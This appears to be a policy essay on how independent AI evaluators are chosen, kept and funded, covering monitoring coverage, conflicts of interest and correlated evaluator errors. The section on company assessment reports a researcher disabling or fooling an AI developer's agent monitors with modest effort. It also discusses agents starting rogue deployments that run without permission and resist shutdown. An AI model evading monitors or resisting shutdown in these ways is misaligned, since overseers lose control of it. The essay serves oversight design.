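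Continuous monitoring can catch changes that would not trigger a retest under either a list of specified changes or a fixed schedule. Suppose an evaluator sends the deployed system 200 harmful requests a week, and the tested version answered 2% of such requests. The evaluator would expect about four harmful answers a week and might raise an alarm at nine or more. If nothing has changed, that threshold produces about one false alarm a year. If a change triples the rate to 6%, the evaluator has about an 85% chance of noticing in the first week.

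The developer could undermine these checks by training the model to refuse the evaluator's questions. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private and regularly compares the model's results on them with its results on questions that others have seen. A large difference suggests that the model has learned the shared questions. Fixed questions also cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought to ask about, or show how the model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested.

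Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample the model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". They could do this by reading real conversations while protecting customers' privacy. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples do not help anyone anticipate problems. Samples show what the deployed version is doing now, while tests can explore what it might do in a situation that has not yet come up.

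How much of the activity a monitor covers also matters. In its March review of Anthropic's report, METR recommended that Anthropic increase its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. A monitor that checks a random tenth of sessions has a 10% chance of covering a single dangerous session and an 88% chance of covering at least one of 20. Partial monitoring is therefore much better at finding repeated misbehaviour than a single serious act.

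### Assessing the company instead of the model

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by assessing the company at regular intervals, as METR does for its Frontier Risk Report. The first report covered developers' internal use of AI agents between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and METR lists a second exercise from August to October.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of a single model at its public release. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before the public can, so a review at release comes too late to prevent any harm the model does inside the company before then. Some findings about a company also still apply after it replaces its models. In a separate project that the first report also discussed, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and disabled or fooled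 its monitoring of AI agents with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the researcher would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. If Anthropic replaced the model but kept the same monitors, the weaknesses would remain, and a more capable model might be better at exploiting them.

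A company-level finding still goes out of date. METR concluded that agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against determined efforts to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. Some of the evidence was already old when METR published the report in May, about nine weeks after the period the report covered.

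A fixed schedule also lets the company prepare for the assessment. It could postpone a risky internal project until the assessment ends, or tighten its monitoring for a month. An evaluator could make this harder by choosing the dates at random and asking for records from the months between assessments. Company-level assessment also cannot replace tests of individual models, because good monitoring does not prevent a released model from helping a customer build a weapon.

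### One evaluator for several versions

If every new version requires a new appointment, the developer can drop an evaluator after each report, so it can favor lenient evaluators without knowing anybody's leanings in advance. Suppose half of a large pool of evaluators are lenient and half are strict. The developer appoints one at random, keeps that evaluator if the report is lenient and otherwise picks another at random. The chance that the evaluator is lenient is 50% for the first version, 75% for the second, 88% for the third and 94% for the fourth. If one appointment covers all four versions, the chance stays at 50%.

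Agreed selection helps because the outside party can object to a replacement evaluator. But frequent appointments still favour whichever side knows the candidates better, as they favoured brokerage firms over investors in American arbitration. A standing appointment, in which one evaluator covers every version for several years, gives that side fewer chances to use its advantage. It works only if the developer cannot end it after a bad report, so the agreement should allow it to be ended only for a defined reason and with the outside party's consent.

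The drawback, Chiodo told Krywko, is that embedded auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were predicting from experience rather than reporting measurements, but their predictions fit the experiments on allegiance.

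Financial auditors have dealt with the same trade-off for decades. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead audit partner to leave a client after five years but lets the client keep the same firm. The EU has gone further since 2016, generally requiring its listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer if the company invites competing bids or uses joint auditors.

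Research on audits gives little support for changing audit firms often. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) studied American companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors had more often failed to warn of the danger in their early years with a client. This might partly be because companies in trouble may look for a new auditor. That explanation works less well in Italy, where listed companies have long had to change audit firms after nine years. Cameran and colleagues (2015) still found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

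Changing the people within a firm looks more promising. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied China, where audit partners must rotate, and found that auditors corrected their clients' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner may be more careful because a colleague will soon be looking at the same accounts, and the new partner may notice things the old one had got used to.

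AI evaluators probably face a similar learning period, since they have to understand a developer's systems before they know what to ask for. But these systems change much faster than most companies' accounts, so some of what a long-serving evaluator knows will be out of date. This weakens the case for terms as long as ten years. A fixed term of perhaps three or four years would cover many versions, and a ban on immediate renewal would remove the hope of reappointment by the same developer.

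The developer could also have two evaluators with four-year terms that start two years apart. Whenever one left, the other would already have two years' experience. This costs more and needs more qualified organisations than exist now. Until there are enough, evaluators could stay on and rotate their lead researchers, provided that the developer has no say over who replaces them.

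## What does agreement between the two sides fail to fix?

Requiring both sides to agree on an evaluator stops either from choosing one alone, but it does not improve the list of candidates or help people who have no say in the choice. The list may be too short, or everyone on it may lean the same way. The two sides may both want a lenient evaluator, or settle on somebody whose views neither of them knows. Using several evaluators, or government evaluators, would ease some of these problems.

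### Too few candidates

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote AEF-1, has twelve member organisations. They include the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, so fewer than twelve could examine a frontier model in depth. The teams are also small, with six METR employees at Anthropic and six people from Apollo at OpenAI.

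Even with $71 million in funding commitments, METR cannot quickly produce people who can examine a training run and whom a developer will trust with its secrets. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that many other evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. It adds that some evaluation staff will probably come from AI companies, whose employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. A newly hired expert may therefore still own shares in a company they could be asked to evaluate.

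Suppose a developer and a regulator find three organisations that could do the evaluation. The first gets a third of its revenue from donations by the developer's employees, and the second advises the regulator for a fee. If both sides insist on an evaluator without conflicts, only the last organisation is left, so they can't choose by striking names, ranking them or drawing lots. They can refuse that organisation, but then the outcome depends on their rule for deadlocks.

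Conflicts like these already exist. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. If Anthropic and the European Commission had to agree on an evaluator, the Commission could object to Transluce and Anthropic could object to METR.

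A longer list would help a lot. If each candidate has a 40% chance of a disqualifying conflict, independently of the others, a list of three has a 35% chance of shrinking to one name or none. With ten candidates, the chance is below 0.2%. The risk is higher for a list of any length if the same donor or former employer creates conflicts for several candidates.

The parties can also make better use of a short list by excluding conflicted individuals instead of whole organisations. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. An evaluator with 40 staff, ten of them conflicted, could still form a team of six. This does not deal with donations to the organisation itself, but both sides could agree that a disclosed donation is too small to matter, whereas a developer choosing alone would make that decision for everybody.

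Other kinds of organisation could join the list. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary with the prompt. A newcomer might therefore notice gaps that the usual evaluators miss. But a large contractor is likely to have commercial ties to developers, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. They would have little reason to be lenient, but a strong reason to exaggerate problems and copy secrets.

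### When the whole pool leans one way

Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that the evaluators resemble one another. In his November post, he points out that the same names recur on their boards. For example, Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism. This movement looks for the most effective ways to improve the world, and many of its members give high priority to risks from AI.

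Bak-Coleman describes a general pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the AI companies were oil companies instead. His test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

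The complaints about METR are more specific:

- Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and other staff came from Anthropic, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*.
- One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Curi reports. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.
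- METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

A widely shared allegation about METR's funding is much less certain. The Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help to fund METR through two grantmaking organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Moskovitz answered that his foundation holds all the shares and he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares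 had not literally gone to his organisation. Even if Bass is right about the money, METR would benefit from a rise in Anthropic's value only if it made the donors richer and they then gave METR more. That is a much weaker incentive than a fee from Anthropic, though readers would still want to know about it.

METR's known donors are also more varied than the allegation suggests. Xataka lists the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences alongside Longview and other funders close to effective altruism.

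AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. A commenter on *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, answers complaints about the revolving door by comparing evaluators with regulators, who often move to and from industry. Both replies explain why the ties exist, but people with such ties can still overlook the same problems.

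It is hard to tell which way the pool is biased. Some White House officials think the evaluators are too close to the developers, which would suggest leniency. Critics of effective altruism more often think its members exaggerate the dangers of AI. *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, whose writer wants to prevent human extinction, argues that evaluations by groups such as Apollo, METR and the British institute have ended up helping AI companies. These critics can all be right about the bias only if its direction varies from question to question.

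METR's November study of Anthropic is some evidence that METR does not simply confirm what its staff already think. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up research substantially, but it estimated that progress had roughly doubled. The result still does not show whether METR favors one side, because people worried about AI might see it as a warning, while investors might see it as a reason to buy Anthropic's shares.

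Agreement between the two sides cannot correct a bias that every candidate shares. Suppose a wide range of experts would put the chance of some harm at 4% on average, but the candidates all come from one circle and average 6%. If the two sides strike the candidates with the highest and lowest estimates, they will still choose someone whose estimate is close to 6%.

The parties could reduce this problem by requiring the list to include candidates with different funders, previous employers and professional training. An aviation safety inspector might know less about AI than a former OpenAI researcher but be quicker to question something that every AI company does. Such evaluators would need technical help, so they might work best on a mixed team.

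### Two parties can agree against a third

An outside party that helps choose the evaluator may want the same thing as the developer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and did not want to impede an industry that was driving the economy and the stock market. A White House official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and were free to slow down if they thought the situation was so dire. If this government and a developer chose an evaluator together, both might prefer one who would not delay a release.

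The five candidates from the section on procedures illustrate this. A is the most lenient and E the strictest. The developer still ranks them A, B, D, C, E, but the government now ranks them B, A, D, C, E. If they take turns striking the candidate they like least, starting with the developer, they remove E, C, D and A, which leaves B. This result passes both tests in de Clippel and colleagues' work, because each party gets one of its two favourites and neither could do better without hurting the other. Someone living next to a laboratory where a misused model might help to start an epidemic would perhaps have chosen E, but had no vote.

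Stein, Gandhi and colleagues similarly argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* that the risks of advanced AI can fall on people who never consented to them. Many of these people live outside the developer's country, so the government that agrees to the evaluator is not accountable to them.

A defender of the arrangement could reply that an elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than an evaluator or a campaign group. Voters may want new medicines and cheaper services soon, and may accept some risk to get them. This is a good answer to people who simply dislike the government's policy, but it is weaker when the government keeps the evaluation secret, because voters cannot judge whether they agree with the risk it accepted for them.

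A third party could also have a strike. In the example, suppose the developer strikes E, the government strikes C, and a representative of the people at risk strikes A. A draw between B and D then gives that representative an even chance of getting D, who had no chance before. But with one strike each, the three parties need a list of at least four names to be sure that one survives, and there may not be four qualified candidates.

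Somebody also has to choose the third party. A legislature could appoint it, with the opposition having a say, or another country's regulator could serve. International bodies can have conflicts of interest too. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that a supposedly independent United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing the evaluator's name, conflicts of interest and report would at least let people who had no say in the choice object to it, though only after the two sides had made it.

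### The candidate nobody objects to

If both sides can strike names, each will tend to remove candidates whose published views it dislikes. Suppose two of five candidates have published lenient evaluations, two have published strict ones, and the fifth has published nothing. The developer strikes the strict pair and the regulator strikes the lenient pair. The fifth gets the job, although neither side had a reason to want them.

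A candidate with no known views may still lean to one side. If leanings follow the normal distribution from the sorting example, such a candidate is as likely to be lenient as strict, and has an 84% chance of being more than 0.2 standard deviations from the middle. The parties would be safer with a candidate whose record shows a leaning of 0.2 standard deviations than with one who has no record.

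Evaluators might also publish less, to avoid offending either side and losing the chance of selection. They could become more careful, but they could also write vague reports and stop publicly criticising developers' methods. There is no sign of this so far, but METR, which has criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, has not yet had to be acceptable to a regulator as well.

The best remedy is to require candidates for the list to have a public record. Each might have to publish two full evaluations, including methods and mistakes. A new organisation could instead evaluate an old system whose faults later became known, and the parties could compare its report with those faults. Candidates would then have to show how they work, but would not need to have taken a position on AI policy.

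### When a second evaluator adds something

The main alternative to one agreed evaluator is several evaluators who study the same question separately and publish their disagreements. The developer and the outside party could each appoint one, as in arbitration, but no third person would need to decide between them. Readers would see both answers, and appointing someone with strong views would be less of a problem because another evaluator could challenge those views.

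OpenAI's four assessors do not check one another's work, because each has a different task. If Transluce misjudged the quality of a test, the other three might not look at it.

Even when two evaluators examine the same question, the second adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If half of each one's misses instead come from a shared blind spot, such as a type of test that the model recognises, both will miss it about 11% of the time. Adding a third evaluator with the same blind spot lowers the chance that all of them miss it only to about 10%, and adding more cannot bring it below 10%.

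Statisticians sometimes express this as an effective number of independent opinions. If *n* equally accurate evaluators make errors with a correlation of *r* between each pair, then:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, two evaluators are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and nine are worth 1.8.

AI judges show how severe the problem can be. *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, a blog post by elmerdata, summarises a paper by Guneet Kohli in which nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes because they made the same mistakes on the same items. By the formula, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44, and adding more judges like them could never make the panel worth more than about 2.3 votes. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than independent voting would have achieved, and the best single judge always did at least as well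 as the whole panel. Human evaluators may be less alike than these models, but METR and Redwood left much of their Hugging Face analysis to AI agents. Evaluators that use similar agents could make similar mistakes even if their staff have nothing in common.

Evaluators can also share errors because methods for testing AI are still immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Two organisations that use the same tests could therefore agree and both be wrong about how the model behaves in real use.

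Two evaluators can also share bad data. In the earlier example of an incomplete export, an evaluator reading 300 transcripts had a 26% chance of finding a fault. If a second evaluator reads another 300 from the same export, their combined chance rises only to about 46%, compared with 95% for one evaluator with the complete record. Here it would be better to spend the money on checking the export than on a second evaluator.

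A second evaluator is therefore most useful when it uses different methods, gathers its evidence separately, and writes its conclusions before seeing the other's. It should also have different funders and former employers, which is a reason to choose the two evaluators as a pair instead of picking the two best candidates separately. If they still disagree, their reports should explain whether the disagreement comes from the evidence, the method or the judgement. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed only in how they counted cheating, but they would have looked like a major disagreement if three organisations had each published one.

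Several reports can make it harder for a regulator to decide whether to allow a release, and the developer will quote the mildest. The regulator could always act on the stricter of two reports, but if the evaluators are equally good and their errors are independent, this would make its decisions stricter by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Averaging the two would avoid that shift, but might hide a serious fault that only one evaluator found. A regulator could average estimates of ability and still investigate any serious fault that either evaluator documents.

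Using two evaluators also takes twice as many qualified people, and the developer has to reveal its secrets to both. With the current pool of evaluators, a second full evaluation makes most sense before a major release or when the first one left an important question open. For smaller updates, a second evaluator could recheck a random part of the first one's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

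### Government evaluators

Government evaluators avoid some of these problems because the developer neither pays them nor decides whether to rehire them. Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine areas, including aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to take a larger role where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, checking was costly, the information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market.

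Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially tests that need access to the model's internals. Private evaluators could audit company practices and run tests that don't need this access, under public oversight. As a rough first approximation, they estimate that doing this properly might take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. They compared who audits each industry but did not measure whether public auditors do better work.

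A government evaluator may also be slow to hire and adapt, and it answers to politicians, who could press it to clear a model they wanted released quickly or to find fault with a company that had angered a minister. Its staff would not be independent of the wider AI community either, because it would have to recruit many of its experts from the same companies and nonprofits.

Legal protection for its budget and its right to publish would help the institute resist political pressure. A developer and its home government could also agree on an institute from another country in the international network, which would have less reason to protect the developer's sales. But the home government might refuse to let foreign officials examine a model with military uses, and the foreign institute might favour its own country's developers.
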